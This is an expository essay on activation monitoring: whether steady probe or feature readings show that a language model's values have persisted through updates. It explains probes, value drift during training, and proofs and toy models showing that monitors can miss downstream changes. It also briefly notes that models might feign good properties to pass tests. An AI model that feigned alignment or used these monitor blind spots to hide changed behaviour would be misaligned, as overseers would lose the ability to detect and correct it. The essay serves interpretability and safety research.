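# Can stable internal readings show that an AI system's values have persisted?

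## Values, value drift and the monitors that read a model's activations

Activation monitoring checks a language model by reading its activations. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes along the way. Researchers have learned to read certain concepts from those numbers, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer deceptive. A developer who trains and updates a model over months can repeat these readings after each change. Even if the reading for harmfulness holds steady, the weight the model gives to harm may have changed. Judging how well steady readings support the conclusion that a model's values have persisted requires some understanding of what the monitors measure and what it means for a model to have values at all.

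### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the arithmetic. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that at token position t and layer l

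h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and samples the next token.

Researchers who read a model's activations usually take h at one layer and position. They often choose the last token of a request, because attention can by then have gathered information from the whole request. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so what an early layer writes may remain there, whether or not later layers use it.

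### Probes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The developer collects examples of both, labels them, runs the model on each and saves h. An ordinary statistical fit then finds a weight vector w and a constant b for which the score

z = w · h + b

comes out positive on harmful requests and negative on harmless ones as often as possible. The dot product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. With a toy activation of two entries, h = (3, 1), and fitted values w = (2, −1) and b = −4, the score is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, which counts as harmful. Such a classifier is a linear probe, and w gives a direction in activation space: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses scores of this form for harmfulness and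 dishonesty. A cruder method skips the fitting and takes the average activation on harmful examples minus the average on harmless ones.

Probes take little effort to build and often work very well on clean data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used a separate probe for each layer, applied to the activation at the last token of each honest or deceptive response. In a model of one billion parameters, the probe at layer 8 of 26 separated the two kinds of response with an AUROC of 0.999. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models using just 100 labelled examples per class.

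AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold, AUROC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold. But a monitor in use needs a threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful cases at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score fell by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same even as a monitor with a fixed threshold started to miss cases.

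The direction depends on how the developer extracts it. In the same study, directions computed from the last token were nearly at right angles to those computed from the maximum over all tokens at the same layer, and deleting the last-token direction left the others essentially intact. So there may be no single harmfulness direction to watch. Input length also matters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs perform poorly when inputs shift from short to long, as they do daily for any deployed model.

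### Features

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are the main way around this, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review how they work and where they fall short. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given input. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

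h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards a close match to h and penalises having many numbers active at once. Each direction d is a feature, and its f shows how active that feature is. The list has to be longer than h because, on the leading hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. They can do this as long as few of the concepts occur at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers guess what each feature means from the texts on which it is most active. These guesses can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recount a case in which annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. The autoencoder also rebuilds activations only approximately. When researchers passed activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model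 predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the autoencoder's own training data. Autoencoders trained on chat text had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general pretraining text tended not to have one.

### Values, as distinct from knowledge

For a language model, a working definition of a value is a lasting tendency to let a certain consideration, such as harm to others, decide what the model does. Suppose a model declines to help a user break into a former partner's email account. If it declined because of the harm to the former partner, it would have helped the user get into their own account. If it declines every request that mentions passwords, harm had little to do with the refusal. The definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* adopts a similar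 definition from earlier work, "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". The definition here also covers actions and requires the tendency to last.

A system can know about a consideration without being guided by it, as a con artist knows which statements are false. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a similar gap in three open chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that come between the request and the reply. At the end of the request, activations grouped by harm. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly lay with the harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay with the harmless ones it accepted. At the last formatting token, activations grouped by the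 model's decision instead. Llama 3 8B refused 96% of harmful requests with the formatting tokens in place and 58.9% without them.

The gap does not always appear. Some harmful requests reworded to be persuasive looked harmless in the activations even at the end of the request, so in those cases recognition had failed. For many others, the activations marked the request as harmful, but the model complied anyway. A monitor that reads harmfulness at the end of a request would detect no problem in those cases.

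### How values drift

Value drift is a change in such a tendency after somebody last checked it. Further training is the obvious cause, and it can change values it doesn't target. Arora, Schluter and colleagues point out in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that values are interrelated, so instilling one can alter behaviour related to another. Even training on narrow technical data can change a model's values. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, fine-tuning a model on buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values.

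Routine updates that add knowledge or skills are a second route, though the evidence concerns activations more than values. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught one model seven tasks in a row by three methods and measured how far its activations on general mathematics inputs had moved. They moved by 26% with the method that changed only a separate memory table, and by 64% and 97% with the two that trained small add-ons to the model's weights. These results show how far ordinary maintenance can shift the numbers that a monitor reads, but they don't show that the model's values changed.

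A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Many assistants store notes about a user between sessions. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), persona cues in such notes changed the reasoning that models wrote out on open-ended questions. The standardised effects (differences in averages, measured in standard deviations) ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.98, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Long conversations can have a similar effect. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats responses' gradual drift from a user's original instructions as a process that may level off, and finds that reminders lower the level at which it settles. Losing track of instructions is at most related to value drift, but a developer who only compares saved versions of a model on fresh prompts would miss any changes that arise through memory or long use.

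### Values changing during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the size and speed of value drift during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation follows, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

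The researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to saved versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They drew five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on a topic is the average probability of each of these three stances. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between two points in training, and drift time is the fraction of training steps the average takes to come close to its eventual high or low.

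Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' values early and substantially. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, that probability changed by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where 72.3% of sampled WildChat items were neutral and 67% of Alpaca items were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the shift in values was a side effect.

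Preference optimisation on two standard datasets then changed the models' values little. The better and worse answers in those datasets differ mainly in style, which Bhatia and colleagues suspected was the reason. So they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, support for immigration drifted by 0.53 under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common algorithm, and by 0.15 under a variant called SimPO. It did not change under PPO, an older method that penalises departures from the starting model.

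Other studies only partly agree on which training stage matters most. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production Gemini models with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning, and finds them remarkably similar on safety tests. The paper warns against extending this result to other model families, and Olmo 3 7B, an open model, is a counterexample. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that its safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. The stage probably matters less than whether its training data contain a contrast in values.

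These studies score models' written answers to questions, and a stance on immigration in a chat reply is weaker evidence of a value than a choice with something at stake. But a shift of 0.38 in the first tenth of a training run is enough reason not to assume that a model's values stay as its developer set them.

### Monitoring a model over time

Behavioural tests like these examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Sharkey and colleagues note that these may not reveal every dangerous behaviour, particularly if training gives models an incentive to feign good properties to pass the tests. Activation readings seem harder to fake, and a linear probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

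The procedure is simple. A developer chooses a concept whose loss would be worrying, say harm to others, and fits a probe or picks out a feature for it. The developer also fixes a layer, a token position and a set of test inputs. Running the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on those inputs gives a baseline reading r₀, which might be the probe's average score, its AUROC or the feature's average activity. After each update the developer runs the new checkpoint on the same inputs, either with the original probe or with one refitted to the new activations, and obtains a reading r. The monitor raises an alarm if

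|r − r₀| > τ,

where τ is a tolerance wide enough to let ordinary noise through. An alarm does not prove drift. Wu's figures suggest that a routine update could move a reading a long way with no change in the model's values, and the developer would have to investigate.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Suppose the monitor runs through a year of updates and r stays within the tolerance. The developer then knows that, on these inputs and at this layer, the activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as they did at the start. This leaves open whether the harmfulness of a request still determines what the model does.

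## Why a stable reading does not entail a stable value

The inference from a stable reading to a persisting value has four premises. Let C be the concept the monitor tracks, such as harm to others.

1. The monitor reads C from the model's activations.
2. The reading has stayed the same since the developer last checked the model's values.
3. If the activations still encode C, then C influences the model's behaviour as it did before.
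4. Having the value consists in that influence.

Therefore the value has persisted.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but the argument fails mainly at premise 3, which claims that a concept keeps its influence for as long as the activations encode it. Developers can make premises 1 and 2, the claims about the reading, more secure with better probes and test inputs, but these improvements don't help with premise 3.

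### Whether the monitor reads the right concept

A probe may pick up any property that coincides with the label in its training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a case from their earlier work. Two other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on a dataset without negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had therefore picked up something other than truth. Many other properties fit such a dataset equally well, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

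If most of the harmful examples in a harmfulness probe's training set mention weapons or drugs, the probe may be detecting those topics rather than harmfulness. A stable reading would then be no evidence that the model's values have persisted.

Using fixed test inputs makes a stable reading even weaker evidence of a stable value. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), a probe on the activations could recover a prompt's benchmark label, but a matched probe on the prompt did nearly as well. The wording of a fixed test input stays the same when the model changes, so a probe that relies on traces of that wording will keep giving the same reading as long as the activations preserve those traces.

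### What counts as the same reading

Whether a reading has stayed the same depends on which probe the developer uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A developer who tolerated a drop of up to 0.1 would have detected a change with the frozen probe but not with the refitted one.

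A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still separates the examples, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. Suppose a model represents harm in the first entry of a two-entry activation, and an update moves it to the second. A frozen probe that reads the first entry can no longer separate the examples, but a refitted probe separates them as well as before. Both results are correct, so a developer has to decide beforehand whether persistence requires the same direction or only some direction that separates the examples.

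A model's treatment of harm may have changed completely even if the probe tracks harm itself, rather than a stand-in for it, and the reading is stable by every available measure.

### Changes downstream of the monitor

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at the point where researchers read it. An upstream part turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part turns the activation into an output. With one small addition, this can be written as

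h = f(x)

y = g(h, x).

Here x is the input text, h is the monitored activation and y is the output. The function f covers everything the model computes to produce h, and g covers the rest. The input x is added to g alongside h because a monitor usually reads one token position, and information from other positions can reach the output through attention without passing through h.

Now suppose an update replaces g with a new function g′ and leaves f alone. The developer runs the updated model on the same test inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Since f hasn't changed, the activations f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) are exactly what they were. Any reading is some function R of those activations, perhaps together with fixed labels, so

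r = R(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) = r₀.

The outputs are now g′(f(xᵢ), xᵢ), and nothing in the argument restricts g′. The updated model might comply with every request it used to refuse. The difference |r − r₀| would still be zero, so even the strictest tolerance would not trigger an alarm.

The proof places no condition on R. It could be a linear probe's average score, its AUROC, the activity of an autoencoder feature, or the accuracy of a refitted probe. Refitting makes no difference because the same fitting procedure on the same activations gives the same probe. R could even be a large nonlinear network that recovers harm from h without error. A better probe therefore can't solve the problem, because the change is in a part of the model that no probe on h measures.

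Most training adjusts every layer, so it usually changes f, but a frozen linear probe can still give the same score. The score changes by w · (h′ − h), where h′ is the new activation, and this is zero whenever the activation moves at right angles to w. With the weights w = (2, −1) and b = −4 used earlier, the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3) both score 1. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the movements that leave the score unchanged span all but one dimension.

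Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reach the same conclusion for a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two linear layers, h = W₁x and y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Changing only W₂ changes what the network does but leaves h the same.

A network's hidden activations can also change while its outputs stay the same. Take a two-layer linear network with hidden activation h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation to Qh but leaves every output the same. In simulations, a linear decoder fitted at the start quickly lost accuracy as a network's weights drifted among such equivalent settings. Something similar happens in trained language models. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that only 14% of the neurons that carried a programming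 construct at 84 billion training tokens still carried it at the end of training, although the model's behaviour had settled and linear probes could read the construct with a median accuracy above 99%. An unchanged encoding is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for unchanged behaviour.

One might object that training doesn't produce a random sample of the networks the algebra allows. Braun and colleagues also show that the two-layer networks most robust to random noise in their weights must have hidden activations that reflect the task. Perhaps in such networks any change in function would also change h.

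Under their formulas, if new training data reverse the sign of every target output, the most robust network for the new data can keep exactly the same hidden activations, because only the readout weights W₂ need to change sign. The network then does the opposite of what it did before, yet a probe on those activations gives the same reading. Halving every target is a smaller change in behavior, but it shrinks the hidden activations to about 71% of their former size (a factor of 1/√2). A probe's average score would reveal the shrinkage, but its AUROC would not, because shrinking every activation by the same factor preserves their order.

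*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This is consistent with the argument above, because the paper counts two activations as functionally similar if they are equally useful for predicting some label. When two versions of a model have equivalent activations at a layer, a new classifier could extract information about harm equally well from either. But the model's values depend on how its own later layers use that information, which the theorem does not cover.

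This pattern also appears in trained models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that a few labelled examples could shift models' answers about who wrote a text, while probe readings on the text itself changed little.

### Text the model writes, and monitors near the output

The proof holds the inputs fixed, but a language model's input changes as it writes a reply, because each token it produces is added to the text it processes next. Suppose an update changes g so that the reply to a dangerous request opens with agreement instead of refusal. From the second token on, the old and new versions process different texts, so even an unchanged f produces different activations. A monitor that runs while the model writes may therefore detect this downstream change.

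The change has to appear in the text before it can appear in the reading, so monitoring the readings has little advantage over reading the replies. When the decision is a single token, as when a model approves or rejects a payment, there may be no later text to read. A developer who wants a clean comparison will also often run both versions of the model on the same saved conversations, which makes the inputs identical again, so the readings can again miss the change.

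The proof also allows less hidden change the closer the monitor is to the output. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note that if two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a transformer's next-token prediction depends only on the last layer's vector at the last position. A developer who recorded that entire vector would have everything that determines the output, except the final matrix that turns it into token scores.

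A reading taken late in the computation leaves little unobserved, but monitoring it amounts to watching outputs and shares the weaknesses of behavioural tests. Much of what it measures is the decision, and it may no longer measure the concept. In the chat models Zhao and colleagues studied, for example, activations at the last formatting token reflected the decision more than the harm. An early reading stays close to the concept but leaves much of the computation unobserved.

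A reading can be taken too early in the token sequence as well as too early in the layers. Laubrock compared saved versions of two models and found that, from the middle layers on, the states at positions after the text, rather than those of the text itself, carried the change in the models' judgements. A monitor that reads the end of a user's request may therefore miss changes at the same layer a few tokens later.

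A developer could compare whole activations at every layer and position. If they all matched on a given input, the output would match too, provided the final matrix hadn't changed. But with shifts as large as those Wu measured, this check would flag nearly every routine update.

### A model with two considerations

A very small model shows which downstream changes matter. Suppose that f extracts two numbers from each request, its benefit to the user and its harm to others, so that h = (benefit, harm). The downstream part computes

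score = benefit − k × harm,

and the model helps if the score is positive. The weight k determines how much harm counts.

Suppose a request has benefit 3 and harm 1. With k = 5, the score is 3 − 5 × 1 = −2, and the model declines. If an update lowers k to 1, the score is 3 − 1 × 1 = +2, and the model helps. A probe that reads the second entry of h gives a harm of 1 both times. It recovers the harm of every request perfectly in both versions, so neither the probe's score nor its AUROC changes.

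Measuring how much harm contributes to the score does not repair the argument, because it misses a change in the weight on benefit. It would catch the original update, after which harm subtracted 1 from this request's score instead of 5. But if k stays at 5 and the weight on benefit triples instead, the score becomes 3 × 3 − 5 = +4. The model then grants the request it previously declined, even though harm is as readable as before and still subtracts exactly 5.

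Values in this model are therefore comparative. If b is the weight on benefit, the model declines whenever

harm > (b / k) × benefit,

so its choices depend on the ratio of the weights and not on either weight alone. Doubling both weights doubles every score and changes no decision. Training that rewards a model for satisfying users could raise b without touching k. A developer who measured only harm's contribution would conclude that nothing had happened.

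The choice of test cases also matters. With benefit 3 and harm 4, the three versions score −17, −1 and −11, so all of them decline. Testing with flagrant requests therefore can't distinguish the versions, because they behave differently only when benefit and harm are close enough for the weights to decide the outcome.

Herrmann and Levinstein give a more general reason why the same encoding can accompany different behaviour. A model's output depends on more than its beliefs, so two models with true beliefs will behave very differently if one aims to tell the truth and the other aims to deceive, even though both do better with more true beliefs. A harmfulness reading resembles a measurement of belief because, at best, it shows that the model has classified the request as harmful. A model needs that classification whether it refuses harmful requests or seeks them out, and which it does depends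 on the rest of its computation.

A language model could keep encoding harm long after the concept had stopped governing its decisions, because it has many other uses for the concept. It needs some grasp of harm to summarise a crime report, answer a question about household chemicals or predict what a frightened person would write next. A defender of premise 3 might reply that networks tend to stop encoding what they no longer use, so continued encoding is a sign of continued influence. This would have some force if recognising harm served only one purpose. Premise 3 may hold as a tendency, but the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from a tendency.

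### Three criteria for a persisting value

Premise 4 equates having the value with the concept's influence on behaviour. This fits the working definition of a value and resembles a common view of human desire. According to the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held, to want tea is to be disposed to get some. Pleasant feelings and recurring thoughts about tea tend to accompany the desire but are not part of it. Rival theories give these feelings and thoughts a larger role, but would be harder to apply to a language model.

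Even if premise 4 is right, "the same influence" remains vague. At least three criteria for a persisting value are available:

- **Same encoding.** The activations encode the concept as they did before.
- **Same causal role.** Changing the encoded concept has the same effect on the model's later computation as it did before.
- **Same choices.** The model makes the same decisions in situations where the value ought to settle the matter.

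A monitor tests only whether the encoding has stayed the same. This is too weak to show even that a model represents harm, let alone that it values avoiding harm. In a similar dispute in neuroscience, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information.

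Harding sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the first condition is met. To test the second, researchers reduce the information about the property, leave the rest of the activation as undisturbed as they can, and check whether the output gets worse "in an expected way".

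Removing information from a model shows that the model was using it only if the output changes in a way that involves that information. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb, and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model instead switches to "was" with 99% confidence, the output has changed, but the verb is still singular. Similarly, if removing information about harm made the model treat harmful and harmless requests alike, that would be a sign that it had been using the information. If it started writing gibberish, the test would show only that the intervention had damaged something.

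Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation of truth. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences, and uniform across subjects. The model should also tend to use it, in the way appropriate to a belief, when determining its output. All four requirements come in degrees. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly require that a representation be reliably decodable and that intervening on it change behaviour as expected.

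These accounts concern representation and belief at a single time, so a criterion for persisting values has to go beyond them. Herrmann and Levinstein say they hesitate to require that beliefs remain consistent while training changes a model's weights. The use condition also requires only that a model use a representation, not that it keep using the representation in the same way. In the small model, harm meets this condition with both k = 5 and k = 1, since removing it changes some decisions in both versions.

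Harding's conditions are relative to a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes them less general and so less explanatory. But the relativity is useful for judging whether a value has persisted, because a model might use its encoding of harm when somebody asks whether a request is harmful and ignore it when deciding whether to help. Checking only whether the model represents harm would miss this difference.

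The criterion of same choices is closest to what a developer cares about, but it doesn't account for the reasons behind those choices. A model that used to decline requests because they were harmful might start declining every request that mentions passwords instead. If the tests were all requests to break into accounts, its choices would be the same as before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the more troubling possibility that a system with misaligned goals could behave well because doing so serves those goals. The paper also notes that failure can be misleading, since a model may fail a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal.

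### Hard cases

The criteria give different results for four changes that an update might make to the small model. Before the update, b = 1 and k = 5, so the model declines requests with benefit 3 when harm exceeds 0.6. "Causal role" in the table means the effect of the encoded harm on the score.

| Change | Declines at benefit 3 when | Same encoding? | Same causal role? | Same choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
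| Influence halved (k = 2.5) | harm exceeds 1.2 | yes | no | not for harm between 0.6 and 1.2 |
| Influence reversed (k = −5) | never | yes | no | not for harm above 0.6 |
| Rival strengthened (b = 3) | harm exceeds 1.8 | yes | yes | not for harm between 0.6 and 1.8 |
| Harm no longer applied to some cases | never in those cases; otherwise harm exceeds 0.6 | not in those cases | yes, where encoded | not in those cases |

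With harm's influence halved, the model still has the value in the sense that it gives some weight to harm and declines seriously harmful requests. But it now grants a range of requests it used to decline. For a developer who approved the model based on its old decisions, the value hasn't persisted in the relevant sense.

The encoding criterion fails most clearly when the value reverses. A request with harm 1 now scores +8, and more harmful requests score even higher. The model still encodes harm as well as before, and it could not favour harmful requests so consistently without that encoding.

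When a rival consideration grows stronger, it is less obvious whether the original value has persisted. Under the working definition, the small model's concern for harm has not, because the definition requires harm to determine what the model does, and for some requests it no longer does. We might naturally describe a similar change in a person differently. If someone becomes more ambitious and lies more often, but dislikes lying as much as before, we might say that their concern for honesty has survived but is now outweighed. The working definition is better for safety purposes, because the 5 points still subtracted for harm don't help the people affected by the model's decisions when the total score is positive.

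The last case differs from the others because the change occurs before the point in the computation that the monitor reads. Suppose that after an update the model's activations no longer represent harm when the victim is a company rather than a person. A probe could detect this, but only if the test inputs include companies as victims. It is harder to tell whether the value has changed. The model may have lost the ability to recognise a kind of harm, much as somebody who cares about animal suffering may wrongly believe that fish feel no pain. Or its value may have narrowed from avoiding harm to others, including companies, to avoiding harm to people. The model's choices could be the same either way, but stating the harm explicitly in the request could help separate the two explanations. If the model then declines, it had probably failed to recognise the harm. If it acknowledges the harm and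 helps anyway, a narrower value is more likely.

A criterion that combines causal role with choices handles these cases better than either does alone. It records the situations in which removing harm from the activations would change the decision, and in which direction, rather than how much harm contributes to the score. In the original model with benefit 3, removing harm turns a refusal into help whenever harm exceeds 0.6. After the four updates, this threshold moves to 1.2 when harm's influence halves and to 1.8 when the rival grows stronger. It disappears when harm's influence reverses or the activations no longer register harm. The model that refuses every mention of passwords also fails the criterion, because it still refuses after harm is removed.

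Applying this criterion still requires judgement. The point can move somewhat while the model still counts as having kept its value, but no formula determines how far. That depends on what the developer relied on the value to prevent.

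## Concepts a probe can decode and concepts a model uses

To judge whether the concept of harm still has the same causal role in a model after an update, developers need a way to measure that role. Measuring it is difficult even in a single version of the model.

An encoded concept can be related to a model's behaviour in at least four ways:

- **Decodable.** A probe can recover the concept from the activations.
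- **Sufficient when added.** Adding the concept's direction to the activations is enough to produce the behaviour.
- **Necessary when removed.** Deleting the concept from the activations stops or weakens the behaviour.
- **Used in normal operation.** The values that the encoded concept takes on ordinary inputs help to determine what the model does on those inputs.

The working definition of a value requires the last of these, but activation monitors measure only decodability.

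### Control tasks

High accuracy is not enough to show that a concept can be decoded from a model, because the probe can learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

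A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more powerful probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this control task. The task gives a word the same tag every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This is unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Whether or not this objection is right, controls of this kind improve only the evidence that a concept is decodable.

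### Three causal tests

Researchers test whether the model depends on a concept by changing the activations and watching the output. Let h be an activation and u a direction of length 1 along which the concept appears to vary. The product h · u measures how far h lies along u. In the simplest form of all three standard tests, researchers replace h with h + cu, run the later layers as usual and compare the new output with the old. The tests differ in the choice of c.

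| Test | c | New activation | Relation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −(h · u) | h − (h · u)u | necessary when removed |
| Steering | a chosen strength α | h + αu | sufficient when added |
| Interchange | h* · u − h · u | h + (h* · u − h · u)u | used in normal operation |

Here h* is the activation that the model computes on a contrasting input, such as a harmless version of a harmful request.

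In the small model described earlier, with its original score of benefit − 5 × harm, the harm direction is u = (0, 1). The model declines a request with benefit 3 and harm 1, which scores −2.

Removal turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), which raises the score to 3. The model then helps, so harm was necessary for the refusal. Steering adds 1 × u to a harmless request, (3, 0), which lowers the score from 3 to −2, so adding harm was sufficient for a refusal. Interchange uses a similar request with benefit 3 and harm 0.2, which scores 2. Copying its harm value into the original request gives (3, 0.2), and the model helps. Copying the original request's harm value into the milder one makes the model refuse it. The difference in harm therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two decisions.

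All three tests agree here because the model encodes harm in only one way and uses that encoding for only one thing. In trained networks the tests often disagree. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the removal and steering formulas to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, but does not treat the results as proof that those directions mediate it.

### Removing a concept completely

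In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned the removal test into a systematic check on probing. They used BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. Because a single removal might leave other traces of a concept, they repeated the process. They fit a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and fit a new probe to what remained, until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words.

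Deleting detailed part-of-speech information from BERT reduced its word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. This meant deleting 585 directions, which would do some damage whichever directions were chosen. Deleting 585 random directions left accuracy at 56.5%, so much of the loss was specific to parts of speech. But deleting information about where phrases begin raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though a probe could read phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy against a baseline of 59%. BERT's last layer encoded phrase boundaries, but word prediction didn't depend on them there.

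Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions. Six is a small sample. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence, but it applies only to one layer and one task, and BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer. When the words to be predicted were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase beginnings and endings lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than deleting random directions did.

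Many later studies delete only the direction that a probe finds. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses an activation with two entries to show why this can mislead. Suppose that a network writes the same fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a refitted probe reads y from the second entry as well as before. If the later layers read y from the second entry, behaviour doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use y.

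In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, probes refitted after the removal recovered their original accuracy in every case that Jiang checked. In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy on another task by only 0.02%, whereas deleting the whole set found by repeated fitting destroyed nearly all of it. The model relied heavily on information that the single deletion had suggested it didn't use. Refitting a probe after the removal takes little effort and can catch this error, though repeated linear fitting can still miss a concept encoded nonlinearly.

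### Directions that detect and steer but fail the removal test

A direction can also fail the removal test because it mixes the concept with another feature that often occurs with it. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes harm, which the model uses, and the second encodes formality, which the model does not use. In the developer's examples, harmful requests tend to be formal. The average activation is (1, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones.

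The difference between the averages, (1, 3), points mostly towards formality. It still separates the examples well, because harmful requests score higher on both entries. It also steers the model, because adding enough of it raises the harm entry until the model refuses. A developer who ran only these two checks would conclude that the model uses this direction.

For an equally harmful request in neutral language, (1, 0), the removal formula gives (0.9, −0.3). The harm entry keeps nine tenths of its value, so the model probably still refuses. For a harmful request in very casual language, (1, −3), the formula gives (1.8, −0.6). Removing the supposed harm direction has nearly doubled the harm entry, and a model that was close to its threshold would refuse more often. When a removal has no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction, the reason may therefore be that the direction was confounded,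 not that the model doesn't use the concept.

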